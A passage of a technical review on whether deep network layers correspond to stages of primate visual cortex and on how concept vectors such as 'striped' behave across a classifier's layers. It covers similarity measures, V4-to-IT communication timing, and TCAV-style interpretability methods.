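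One possible objection is that late layers are simply easier to reproduce from brain data. An early layer holds fine detail about every part of the picture, which a few thousand noisy voxels can't supply, while a late layer needs little more than a rough idea of the category. Sexton and Love give three answers. First, saying that V1 corresponds to an early layer is a claim about function, so they think anyone who makes it should have to show that V1 data can perform that layer's function. Second, random noise added to a layer shrinks as it passes through later layers, so early errors don't grow. Third, when they replaced brain activity with 1,200 numbers summarizing each image's pixels, the earliest layers worked best, so the method isn't biased against them in principle.

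These answers are good but not quite conclusive. Pixel data have no measurement noise, and a fitted map's errors aren't random, because the map systematically loses fine detail. A more convincing control would be to build an artificial V1 from the network's first layer, blur it into voxels, add realistic noise and run the same test. If this artificial V1 also worked best at a late layer, we could conclude little from the result for the real V1.

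V1 isn't necessarily a late stage just because it contains category information. Photographs of airplanes tend to be blue and those of frogs tend to be green, so color and texture alone could help a late layer identify the category. The safest reading is that the familiar order describes most of the variance in each area, but not all of the usable information.

### What a linear fit overlooks

A regression can form any weighted sum of a layer's units, so it is indifferent to which features the units stand for. Suppose one network has a unit for stripes, $s$, and a unit for horse shape, $e$. A second network has units for their sum and difference, $u = s + e$ and $v = s - e$. A voxel that responds as $2s + e$ is perfectly predictable from both, because

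$$1.5u + 0.5v = 1.5(s+e) + 0.5(s-e) = 2s + e$$

The two networks get the same score, although only the first has a stripe unit. Other measures of similarity allow less freedom. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested which ones recover known structure. They compared 35 vision networks and checked whether networks of the same family (same architecture and kind of training) came out as more alike than networks of different families. They scored each measure by $d'$, the difference between the average similarity within and between families, divided by the typical spread.

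| Measure | Differences it ignores | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotations of the space | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | The order of the units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | Rotations and reflections | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Anything a weighted sum can undo | 2.09 |
| SVCCA | Any reversible linear change in either system | 1.02 |

Measures that fit a map from one system to the other were less discriminating when the map had more freedom. RSA, which fits no map, was the most discriminating.

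The researchers then used fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs to compare visual areas across four people. They assigned V1 to V4 to levels 1 to 4 and higher ventral cortex to level 5, then tested whether areas closer in level were more similar. Of the individual measures, RSA and the related measure CKA recovered this order best, and the fitted maps did worse as they became more flexible. A combination of all the measures did better than any single one.

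This is useful for choosing a measure, but it's easy to apply too broadly. Wu and colleagues compared brain areas with each other, and those comparisons can be checked against independent evidence from wiring and timing. No such evidence exists for matching network layers to brain areas. A researcher who preferred RSA because it put the layers in the expected order, and then cited that order as a finding, would be arguing in a circle.

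### Three visual streams

The ventral stream is one of three visual pathways in the human cortex. A dorsal stream toward the top of the brain helps to guide actions, and a lateral stream processes motion and social information. A network trained to name objects ought to resemble the ventral stream most. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, tested this with fMRI data from four people and got very different answers from different measures. Their scores for AlexNet were:

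| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Linear prediction puts the dorsal stream first, and only the last measure clearly singles out the ventral stream. (Scores are comparable within a row, but not between rows.)

Sparse component alignment starts by splitting a table of responses, with one row per image and one column per voxel, into 20 components. Each component has a response to every image and a weight in every voxel, and none of these numbers can be negative. Rotating the space would make some negative, so the components depend on how the system's own units are tuned, which RSA and linear prediction largely ignore. The researchers ran this procedure 50 times and gave each pair of images a value equal to the fraction of runs in which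 both had the same strongest component. For example, a zebra and a horse that matched in 45 runs got 0.9. They made one table of these values for the brain and another for the network, and correlated the two.

The ventral stream's components included ones for faces, scenes, bodies, food and text, and the lateral stream's included ones for group interactions and hand actions. This suggests that AlexNet and the ventral stream share features as well as information, but when Marvi and colleagues paired each brain component with one network component and correlated their responses directly, the match was only modest in all three streams. The network seems to group images much as the ventral stream does without having the same set of components.

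The ventral hierarchy may also end in more than one place. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used RSA to compare 37 vision and language models with the brains of eight people looking at natural scenes. For vision models, early visual areas matched the shallowest layers best, as expected. Farther along the hierarchy, a ventromedial region that processes the layout of scenes matched a wide range of layers about equally well, while a lateral region that responds to people and animals matched layers better the deeper they were.

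The scene region lacked the clear best layer found elsewhere, which is evidence against a single ventral hierarchy that runs parallel to the network's layers. Of the three main regions, only the lateral one matched language models, which were given captions of the photographs instead of the images. Those models showed no progression from early to late layers. The full two-route pattern appeared only with pictures rich in scenes and social content.

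### The same accuracy from different predictions

Two networks can predict an area's responses equally well but capture different parts of them. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, looked for such cases in V1 through V4, using 515 photographs that eight people had each seen at least three times. They split the repeated trials in half and found the patterns of activity across voxels that one half reliably predicted in the other. These patterns are the response dimensions that a good model should reproduce. There were few of them, and the first three carried 89% of the total weight on average.

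They then measured how much of each dimension a model's predictions could express. If $u$ is a reliable dimension and the columns of $Q$ span the patterns that the model predicts, the coverage is

$$\lVert Q^\top u\rVert^2$$

Suppose there are two voxels, a model's predictions vary only along (1, 0), and the brain's reliable dimension is (0.6, 0.8). The coverage is 0.6² = 0.36, so the model misses most of that dimension no matter how accurately it predicts the first voxel.

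Nakamura and colleagues found 29 cases in which a trained network and a randomly initialized network of the same design had accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 21 of them, the trained network covered the reliable dimensions better, and the gap was larger than the one that usually separates two human brains used as predictors with equal accuracy. The average accuracy differed by only 0.002. This partly supports correspondence, because it shows that training brings networks closer to the visual cortex in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. But it undermines any argument that a layer matches an area because it predicts the area well, since random weights can sometimes predict it about as well.

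*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares how similarity varies across several brain areas at once. As Nakamura and colleagues summarize it, networks with similar scores for individual areas can differ in whether they reproduce the brain's relationships between areas. Nakamura and colleagues also cite work showing that some of the network dimensions that help to predict brain activity can't themselves be predicted from brain activity. A linear fit from network to brain would never show this, because it can give unneeded features a weight of zero.

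How a researcher summarizes a layer can matter more than which network the layer comes from. Baghel and colleagues used network layers to predict EEG signals, electrical activity measured on the scalp, in ten people. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the peak correlation was 0.467 when they averaged the vectors of all the image patches and 0.660 when they kept every patch separate. The peak correlations for six quite different convolutional networks were all between 0.636 and 0.654.

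In those six networks, the fit peaked in early layers and weakened with depth. This was true even of CORnet-S, whose designers named its four main stages V1, V2, V4 and IT. A layer's name is not evidence that it matches that brain area. But these results don't show that the "IT" stage is nothing like IT, because scalp electrodes can't isolate IT and these ones sat over the back of the head.

### Whether the same order means the same concepts

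The claim that network layers correspond to brain areas has two parts. The first is that the best-matching layer gets deeper as one moves from V1 toward IT. The second is that matched stages contain the same concepts and build them in the same way. The first can be true without the second. For example, a network that recognized zebras by coat texture and a brain that recognized them by outline could both progress from edges to larger patterns to animals.

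Defenders have a strong case that layers and brain areas match in order, because the result holds across methods with different weaknesses. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) found it with RSA, which fits no weights. *Brain2GAN* found it with microelectrodes, which don't blur neighboring tissue as fMRI does. It also appears in the early visual areas when the models are transformers, and in high-level ventral cortex when the measure is sparse component alignment. An artifact of regression or fMRI would be unlikely to appear in all of these results.

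Studies that match layers to brain areas also provide some evidence about what those areas represent. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained networks account for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones, so learned features matter there. When Güçlü and van Gerven misidentified a photograph from activity in V4 and LOC, they usually picked one with a similar meaning but a different layout.

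Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of six vision models and looked for the single feature whose activation profile best matched each voxel's over thousands of photographs. The best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.24. If the features were unrelated to the voxels, the best of several hundred thousand would reach only about 0.05 over 9,000 images. Features that matched the brain's face, body, scene, word and food regions also responded to those categories. Matching each voxel to a single feature avoids the problem with weighted sums.

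Mao and colleagues also report scores of 0.87 to 0.94 for how well the order of layers follows the visual hierarchy, but these are less impressive than they sound. They sorted areas into two levels, V1 to V4 and everything higher, and took the cosine between the voxels' levels (0 or 1) and their best layers. If half the voxels were in the higher group, assigning every voxel to the same layer would still score 0.71.

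Good vision systems don't necessarily follow this order either. In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) measured it in 29 networks and found that those better at recognizing images tended to follow it less. The order depended on a single path from one layer to the next and on units that combine information from wide areas of the image. The 2016 comparison also found the same progression in the dorsal stream, so it isn't specific to recognizing objects. This may be because receptive fields grow with depth in all of these systems, which would produce a rough order even if the features differed.

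The evidence therefore supports a rough correspondence between the order of network layers and the order of brain areas, at least for standard convolutional networks and for most of the variance in each area. The evidence that layers and areas share content is weaker. Networks and the ventral stream both have features for faces and food, but in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, fitting weights to the features improved the match with human IT by another 124%, so the features they share occur in different proportions. Intermediate stages may not correspond, since the middle face patches matched a different layer for each property tested.

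None of these studies tests whether the two systems build their concepts in the same way, because each comparison involves only one layer and one area. Combining the two main methods would come closer to testing this. A researcher could map V4 activity onto its matching layer, as Sexton and Love did, run the result forward through the network to the layer that matches IT, and then use an encoding model to predict IT's responses. If the network gets from one stage to the next as the cortex does, these predictions should be about as accurate as those of a map fitted directly from V4 to IT, and much more accurate than predictions made the same way with the weights between the two layers scrambled.

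## What V4 passes to IT in the first 150 milliseconds

Fitting a map directly from V4 to IT requires recording from both areas at the same time. A researcher can then measure how well activity in V4 predicts activity in IT a few hundredths of a second later, and identify which patterns of V4 activity the prediction depends on. An earlier study used this method at the start of the ventral stream and found that only a small part of V1's activity mattered for predicting activity in V2.

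### Communication subspaces

Semedo (2018), in *Inter-area communication in the brain*, analyzed simultaneous recordings from V1 and V2 in macaques viewing gratings. (Semedo and colleagues published the main result as a paper in 2019.) Two areas that respond to the same picture will have correlated activity even if no signal passes between them, so Semedo subtracted each neuron's average response to each grating, leaving only the fluctuations from one presentation to the next.

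Let $X$ contain the V1 fluctuations, with one row per moment and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ contain the V2 fluctuations in the same form. Ordinary regression fits a separate set of V1 weights for every V2 neuron. Reduced-rank regression makes all the V2 neurons share a small number $r$ of weighted sums. It does this by choosing the matrices $U$ and $V$, each with $r$ columns, that minimize

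$$\lVert Y - XUV^\top\rVert^2$$

Each column of $U$ defines one weighted sum of V1 activity, and $V$ sets how strongly each V2 neuron depends on each sum. Together, the sums define the communication subspace. Patterns of V1 activity that leave all the sums unchanged are private to V1. (A transcoder also predicts an output from an input, but through many rarely active features instead of a few shared dimensions.)

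Suppose three V1 neurons have activities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and three V2 neurons respond as $x_1 + x_2$, $x_3$ and $2(x_1 + x_2) - x_3$. Two quantities, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3$, are enough to predict all three V2 responses. If the first V1 neuron fires five more spikes and the second fires five fewer, the V2 responses stay the same, but a decoder trained on V1 could still detect the change.

Researchers choose $r$ by increasing it until predictions on new trials stop improving. Reduced-rank regression computes the full predictions of an ordinary regression, then keeps the $r$ directions in which those predictions vary most. Keeping the $r$ strongest dimensions of the regression weights would give the wrong answer, because a large weight contributes little if V1 activity hardly varies in its direction (Wu and Pillow, 2025, *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*).

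Semedo used one group of V1 neurons to predict both V2 neurons and a second group of V1 neurons, matched to the V2 neurons in number and firing rates. The predictions accounted for 15.2% of the variability in V2 and 12.9% in the second V1 group. They needed an average of only 2.2 dimensions for V2, compared with 3.5 for V1. Both averages depend on how many neurons and trials are available, so they are not the true dimensions of the connection. The comparison is more trustworthy, because the gap between V2 and V1 widened when the analysis included more neurons or trials.

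V1's largest fluctuations were not the ones that best predicted V2. The map from V1 to V2 also changed somewhat with the stimulus, so the true relationship isn't strictly linear. A subspace fitted to one grating predicted responses to a perpendicular grating about 75% as well as a subspace fitted to the perpendicular grating itself.

Semedo suggests that private dimensions let an area send different signals to different targets, but a low-dimensional subspace between areas doesn't have to exist for that purpose. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026) modeled V1 and V2 as circuits in which the activity of neighboring neurons scales down each neuron's response. A low-dimensional subspace emerged although they had not tuned the model to produce one, and removing the scaling raised its dimension.

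### Feedforward and feedback patterns

V2 and V4 also send signals back to V1. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas* (Semedo, Jasper and colleagues, 2022) separated the two directions by their timing. The study used canonical correlation analysis, which takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity in each area and chooses the weights that make the two sums correlate most strongly. If V1's sum correlates best with V4's sum from slightly later, V1 is leading.

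In two awake monkeys, V1 led V4 by about 25 milliseconds shortly after a grating appeared, but by 125 milliseconds after onset, V4 was leading V1. The weighted sums had also changed. In the later period, the early sums captured only 27% of the correlation that newly fitted sums did. The same neurons took part in both directions, so the difference was in their patterns of activity.

The contrast between the periods Semedo and colleagues call "feedforward-dominated" and "feedback-dominated" was smaller than those labels make it sound. They compared the total correlation at lags where V1 leads with the total at lags where V4 leads. On average, the split was about 54 to 46 early on and 48 to 52 later. Still, the shift appeared in all five recording sessions, and it disappeared when they shuffled the trials, which keeps each area's typical response but breaks the link between the areas.

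If feedforward and feedback signals use separate patterns, a concept that feedback brings to V1 may be represented by a pattern that has little effect on V4.

### Two V4 signals within one response

*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to V4 and IT, testing whether V4's contribution to IT stays the same throughout the first 100 milliseconds or so of a response. Many studies average the response over this period and treat it as a single forward pass.

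The recordings came from 64-electrode arrays across V1, V4 and IT in two macaques, with 16 arrays in one animal and 15 in the other. The monkeys looked at 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 categories, for 250 milliseconds at a time. The main analysis used local field potentials, slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells near an electrode.

To isolate V4's contribution, the researchers used Granger causality, as Sexton and Love did, and fitted two regressions for each IT array. The first predicts the array's activity $Y$ at time $t$ from its own activity at an earlier time $t-d$:

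$$\hat Y_t = W\,Y_{t-d}$$

The second adds the activity $X$ of all V4 electrodes at that earlier time:

$$\hat Y_t = W_r\,Y_{t-d} + W_i\,X_{t-d}$$

V4's contribution is the increase in explained variance from the first model to the second. For example, if IT's past activity explained 40% of the variance and adding V4 raised this to 46%, V4's contribution would be six percentage points. The researchers repeated the comparison for times up to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared and for delays from 2 to 80 milliseconds.

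V4's contribution peaked twice, in every IT array and in both monkeys. Anthes and colleagues chose one pair of times to represent each peak:

| | First peak | Second peak |
|---|---|---|
| Time of V4 activity | 46 ms | 80 ms |
| Time of IT activity | 74 ms | 120 ms |
| When its predictions best explained IT's geometry, relative to the other model | 56–96 ms | 106–152 ms |
| Most similar layers of ResNet18 | Early | Late |

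The weights $W_i$ were similar for models fitted at neighboring times but differed between the two peaks. The researchers then used RSA to compare how the models' predictions arranged the 1,000 pictures. Predictions for two different IT arrays at the same peak were more alike than predictions for the same array at different peaks. They also compared the predictions with the layers of ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained to classify photographs. The early model's predictions best matched early layers, and the late model's best matched late layers.

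The researchers also applied both models to V4 activity from the entire response. Even late in the response, the early model's predictions resembled early layers more than the late model's predictions did. This suggests that V4 carries both kinds of information at the same time, in different patterns, and that IT activity depends first on one pattern and then on the other. This change happens close to 100 milliseconds, when face cells switch codes, though Anthes and colleagues did not test faces separately.

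The difference in weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because fitted weights depend on how the V4 electrodes vary together as well as on how V4 influences IT. Suppose an IT electrode always follows V4 electrode 1. If V4 electrodes 1 and 2 carry identical signals at 46 milliseconds, the kind of regression used here will give them weights of roughly (0.5, 0.5). If their signals differ at 80 milliseconds, it will give (1, 0). The cosine between these weights is 0.71, even though V4's influence on IT hasn't changed. Semedo and colleagues designed their comparison of feedforward and feedback patterns to avoid this problem. Fitting the V4 models to data with a fixed, simulated connection would show how much of the difference comes from changes in how the V4 electrodes vary together.

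### Categories in the course of the response

If IT settled into a stable pattern after the early changes, a decoder could use that pattern alone. Anthes and colleagues compared decoders that identified which of the 100 categories a picture belonged to, and tested them on pictures not used in training. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Decoder | IT activity it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
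| Linear | Best single 10 ms bin | 23.5% |
| Linear | Average from 70 to 170 ms | 24.6% |
| Recurrent | The same average, repeated | 25.4% |
| Recurrent | 20 bins from 50 to 240 ms, shuffled during training | 30% |
| Recurrent | The same 20 bins in order | 42.5% |

The recurrent decoder is a small network that takes in the bins in order and updates a running summary. It hardly beat the linear decoder when both received the average, so its greater flexibility doesn't explain its success with the full response.

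Averaging a response over time can lose information about category. In an invented example, one electrode responds to four categories with the values (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), where the first number is the response in an early time bin and the second is the response in a late one. Either bin alone only splits the categories into two pairs. The average identifies the first and last categories but can't separate the middle two, which both average 1. The two bins together identify all four.

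The electrode in the example carries different information at two times without any special dynamics, and the same could be true of IT. Shuffling removes the order of the bins, but it also removes the decoder's access to which time each bin came from. A linear decoder with separate weights for all 20 bins would use the times without modeling how one pattern leads to the next. If it also reached about 42%, that would show that different moments carry different information, but not that the path between them matters. The full response also covers nearly twice as much time as the average.

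The researchers ruled out timing differences across IT as the explanation for the full response's advantage over the average. Some parts of IT respond sooner than others, so no single bin is the most informative for every electrode. But the full response still gave better results when they trained decoders on each array separately.

### From prediction to influence

Anthes and colleagues acknowledge that their models are correlational. V2, for example, could send the same signal to V4 and, by a slower route, to IT, so that V4 would predict IT without influencing it. Including IT's own past doesn't rule this out, because the shared signal may not have reached IT yet. Anthes and colleagues also kept each picture's average effect in the data, which Semedo removed, because they needed it to compare how the predictions arranged the pictures. As a result, V4 might predict IT only because both areas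 respond to the same properties of a picture at different speeds.

Field potentials are also harder to interpret because they reflect the currents that enter cells as well as the spikes that leave them, so a V4 field potential may partly measure what V4 receives. This could help explain a useful V4 signal at 46 milliseconds, well before the average V4 latency of 104 milliseconds that Kreiman tabulated for anesthetized monkeys. Semedo and colleagues emphasize that areas relay spikes, not field potentials, although their own feedforward results also appeared in the fast (gamma-band) part of the field potential. Anthes and colleagues repeated the decoding with multi-unit activity, a measure of local spiking, and the full response again worked best, but they reported the two V4 peaks only for field potentials.

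The arrays also cover only patches of each area. The two monkeys had 192 and 256 electrodes in V4 before the researchers excluded the unresponsive ones. A signal that seems to reach IT at the second peak might have been present earlier in a part of IT with no electrodes.

Switching an area off gives more direct evidence of its influence. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) silenced either V1 or LM in mice. LM is a higher visual area that many researchers regard as the mouse counterpart of V2. While a mouse viewed a grating for half a second, they silenced one area for 150 milliseconds by using light to activate inhibitory neurons. They varied the starting time in steps of about 65 milliseconds and recorded the effect in the other area.

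Silencing V1 lowered the firing of LM neurons by a median of 33%. Silencing LM raised the firing of some V1 neurons and lowered that of others. Many neurons depended on the other area only at certain times, in some cases for less than 100 milliseconds. These periods were consistent across trials for each neuron but differed between neurons.

So one visual area's influence on another can change within a single response, which correlations alone could not establish. This makes the macaque result more plausible, but it doesn't show that V4 sends IT simple information first and categorical information later. Silencing V4 from about 70 milliseconds onward would test that. If V4 does send information in that order, IT's early response should stay roughly the same, while its later resemblance to deep network layers should weaken.

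### Network depth as time in the brain

Anthes and colleagues found that IT's recorded activity resembled early layers of ResNet18 first and late layers afterwards, as did the part of it that V4 predicted. *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy* (Xiao, Vinken and Livingstone, 2025) reports the same order in separate recordings from IT. The images that drove neurons best early in the response were simpler, or had fewer parts, than those that drove them best later. Similarity to early layers also appeared sooner and faded faster than similarity to deep layers.

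A circuit with internal connections can do the work of several layers by running for several steps. Let $h_t$ be its activity at step $t$, $x$ the input from the image, $A$ the weights of the internal connections, $C$ the input weights and $f$ a nonlinear function. Then

$$h_{t+1} = f(A h_t + C x)$$

A recurrent network that starts from $h_0 = 0$ computes $f(Cx)$, $f(Ah_1 + Cx)$ and $f(Ah_2 + Cx)$ in its first three steps. A three-layer network would compute the same values if its layers shared the weights $A$ and each received the image. The same neurons would correspond to layer 1 at the first step and layer 3 at the third, so depth in the network would correspond partly to time in the brain.

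The recordings don't show that IT works this way. V4's second signal already resembled late layers, so some of the extra processing may happen before the signal reaches IT. In *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo propose a different role for later activity. About 30 milliseconds after the initial response, neurons in intermediate face-processing areas reduced their responses to typical arrangements of face parts. Issa and colleagues interpret this as an error signal, in which feedback cancels the part of the response that higher areas can already account for. The remaining activity would be a correction to the first response rather than the output of a deeper layer.

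Sexton and Love's finding that V4 activity worked best at a late layer of a network might also depend on timing. Repeating their test with V4 activity from 46 and from 80 milliseconds would show whether the result holds throughout the response or only after the first signal has passed.

Kar and colleagues found that feedforward networks match IT less well later in the response. Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, describe an experiment in which inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex left early IT activity largely intact but weakened later activity. It also made objects harder to decode from IT in pictures that normally take 150 to 180 milliseconds to resolve. A network trained only to classify pictures has no obvious counterpart to this input from prefrontal cortex. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) found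 that feedforward networks predicted a significant share of IT's responses to videos between about 90 and 180 milliseconds, but much less between 480 and 570. Recurrent networks did about as well, and training on video improved the late predictions only modestly.

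## The concept "striped" tested at every layer of an image classifier

Researchers studying an artificial network can record every unit and know every weight, so they don't have to infer from a few electrodes what one stage passes to the next. But they still have to decide what counts as the same concept at two layers. The simplest approach is to use the same label at every layer. A researcher collects photographs of striped things, looks for "striped" at each layer separately, and compares the results.

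### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual tool for this, the concept activation vector (CAV). The researcher shows the network the striped photographs and a set of random ones, records the activity at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points toward the striped side.

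So far this is ordinary linear decoding. To find out whether a class such as "zebra" depends on stripes, Kim and colleagues added a step called testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activity for photograph $x$, $h_k$ the score for class $k$ that the rest of the network computes from that activity, and $v$ the CAV. The sensitivity

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the class score rises when the activity moves slightly along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs $X_k$ for which this rate is positive:

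$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra photographs have gradients (2, 1), (0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Their sensitivities are 2, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.2, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the signs, so the third photograph counts as much as the first.

Training on any two sets of images produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this check removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

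The researchers also tested TCAV on a task where they knew the correct answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. In GoogLeNet, stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers, while some other concepts had more influence near the output.

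### When two vectors have the same effect

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether the vectors for one concept at two layers have the same effect on the network. Let $f$ be the function that turns the earlier layer's activity $a_1$ into the later layer's activity $a_2$. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

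Adding "striped" at the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect as adding it at the later layer. This causal test works even if the layers have no coordinates in common, and two layers related by a rotation would pass it.

If a layer $f$ includes a nonlinear step, adding a fixed vector $v_1$ to its input generally does not add a fixed vector $v_2$ to its output. Suppose $f$ is a ReLU on a single unit and $v_1$ is 2. If the unit's activity is 3, adding 2 raises the output by 2. If the activity is −1, the output rises only from 0 to 1, and if it is −5, the output stays at 0. The output changes by a different amount in each case, so no single $v_2$ fits all three.

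Nicolson and colleagues prove a general version for smooth functions. Rearranging the definition gives $v_2 = f(a_1 + v_1) - f(a_1)$. Because $v_2$ is the same for every input, the slope of $f$ at any point $a_1$ must equal its slope at $a_1 + v_1$. So $f$ must be the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with period $v_1$. A network could in principle compute such a function, but it would be a strange coincidence if its period matched the vector for stripes.

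The proof covers all possible activity, but real photographs produce only some of it. If the units that matter for stripes always stayed above zero, a ReLU would act on them as a linear function and consistent vectors would exist. Nicolson and colleagues therefore tested "striped" in late layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They moved the activity at one layer along its CAV, by about 1% of the activity's average length, and ran the network forward to a later layer. Then they measured how far the result was from the activity they got by adding a vector directly at that later layer.

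The error was smallest, though not zero, for a vector optimized to match. It was larger for the later layer's own "striped" CAV, and larger again for CAVs trained on random images and for random directions. The two "striped" vectors are therefore related but not equivalent. The definition is stricter than persistence requires, because a stripe signal could survive while having a larger effect on some photographs than on others.

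### A cross that helps at one layer and hurts at the next

Contradictory TCAV scores are a more practical problem. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements. Each image contains four objects that vary in color, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "solid red squares". They trained a network with six convolutional layers until it made almost no mistakes.

For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated that crosses counted toward the class at the fourth layer and against it at the fifth. Linear classifiers could identify shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both layers, so neither layer's concept vector was obviously a failure. No object is both a cross and a square, so crosses should count against the class or make no difference, and the fourth layer's score is probably misleading.

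In ResNet-50, the "striped" classifiers were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. But only the last of these layers indicated that stripes made the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while earlier layers indicated no sensitivity. (Leopards have spots, which is a reason to doubt that the vector stands for stripes alone.)

To find out how common such conflicts are, the researchers took the share $p$ of layers whose TCAV score was above the level for random vectors and computed

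$$|2(p - 0.5)|$$

If six of eight layers are above that level, the result is 0.5. Complete agreement gives 1, and tossing a coin for each of eight layers would give about 0.27 on average. The averages were 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50. Most combinations of concept and class therefore had fairly consistent results across layers, but 23% of those in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. Someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether their combination is one of these.

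### Different components or different correlates

Nicolson and colleagues speculate that the vectors at different layers represent different components of the same concept. They generated images that strongly activate the "car" vector at each layer. The images contained box-like shapes at earlier layers and recognizable sections of cars at later layers. If so, the conflicting scores could all be correct, because each layer's test would measure a different component of the concept "car".

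The other reading is that each vector picks up whatever correlates with the label. Nicolson and colleagues also provide evidence for this. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shape that could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and TCAV then indicated that the class "striped triangles" depended on red. But triangles also came in other colors, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red at all.

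Even a property uncorrelated with stripes can change the vector. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain this with an idea from brain-imaging research. A classifier's weights separate two groups partly by canceling out anything that interferes with the separation.

Suppose stripes raise unit 1 by 2, while brightness raises units 1 and 2 equally. The best linear classifier for stripes subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the brightness, so the CAV points along (1, −1) even though stripes move the activity along (1, 0). Now suppose the class score is unit 1 plus twice unit 2. Adding stripes raises this score, but moving along the CAV changes it by 1 − 2 = −1, so the TCAV score is 0.

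If the next layer does the subtraction itself, brightness affects only unit 2 there. The CAV becomes (1, 0) and the TCAV score becomes 1. The two layers have opposite results, although stripes move the activity along (1, 0) and have the same effect on the class in both layers. The contradiction over "cross" could have arisen in the same way.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Comparing pairs of images that differ only in the concept is one way to remove distractors. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs by inserting timestamps into skin photographs, brightening X-rays of hands and swapping the parts of synthetic birds. The change in activity within each pair shows the concept's true direction. They compared this direction with the classifier's vector and with a simpler vector, the difference between the average activity with and without the concept. The simpler vector was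 closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for all three sets of images, although the classifier's vector separated the images better.

The same test would work on Elements, where a researcher could replace a cross with another shape and change nothing else. If vectors from these pairs still gave opposite results at the fourth and fifth layers, the network would be using crosses differently at the two layers. If the conflict disappeared, the classifiers would have caused it.

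Without such pairs, averaging doesn't remove properties that accompany the concept. If most of the striped photographs show animals, the difference between the averages will include fur. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by keeping a network fixed and changing only the images used to examine it. They trained a VGG-16 to classify skin photographs, then inserted a picture of a microscope lens into test images. The network had never seen the lens, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. But as they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that linear decoding assigned to the lens rose to 12% of the total for all concepts.

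Their own method, ICON, splits the variance of a layer's activity among all the labeled concepts and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. It attributed less than 1% of the variance to the lens in the last two layers. The researchers also compared this network with one whose training data had the lens in 40% of the melanoma images. Early layers of both networks represented the lens. In the network that had learned to rely on it, the lens's share of the variance stayed large through to the output, while in the other it had faded by four layers before the output.

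ICON gives better evidence of persistence than accurate classifiers at successive layers, because it separates what a network only encodes from what it also carries forward to its decision. But ICON requires labels for the relevant concepts and depends on the network encoding them linearly. It also assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor by convention, so it can't establish which of two concepts the network uses when they nearly always occur together.

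Researchers can also test whether a label stands for one thing within a single layer. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that, in a simple case, a classifier trained to recognize shapes among red objects works on blue ones only to the extent that the shape directions for the two colors align. Directions for the same concept often don't align across very different kinds of images. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) examined 46 vision models and found, for example, that the direction from two to three can differ between handwritten digits and hand gestures. If a "striped" vector trained on shirts failed on zebras at the same layer, that layer would have no single "striped" concept to follow to the next.

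### One vector for all layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat the differences between layers as a fault to correct. Their Global Concept Activation Vector combines the CAVs from all the layers in three steps:

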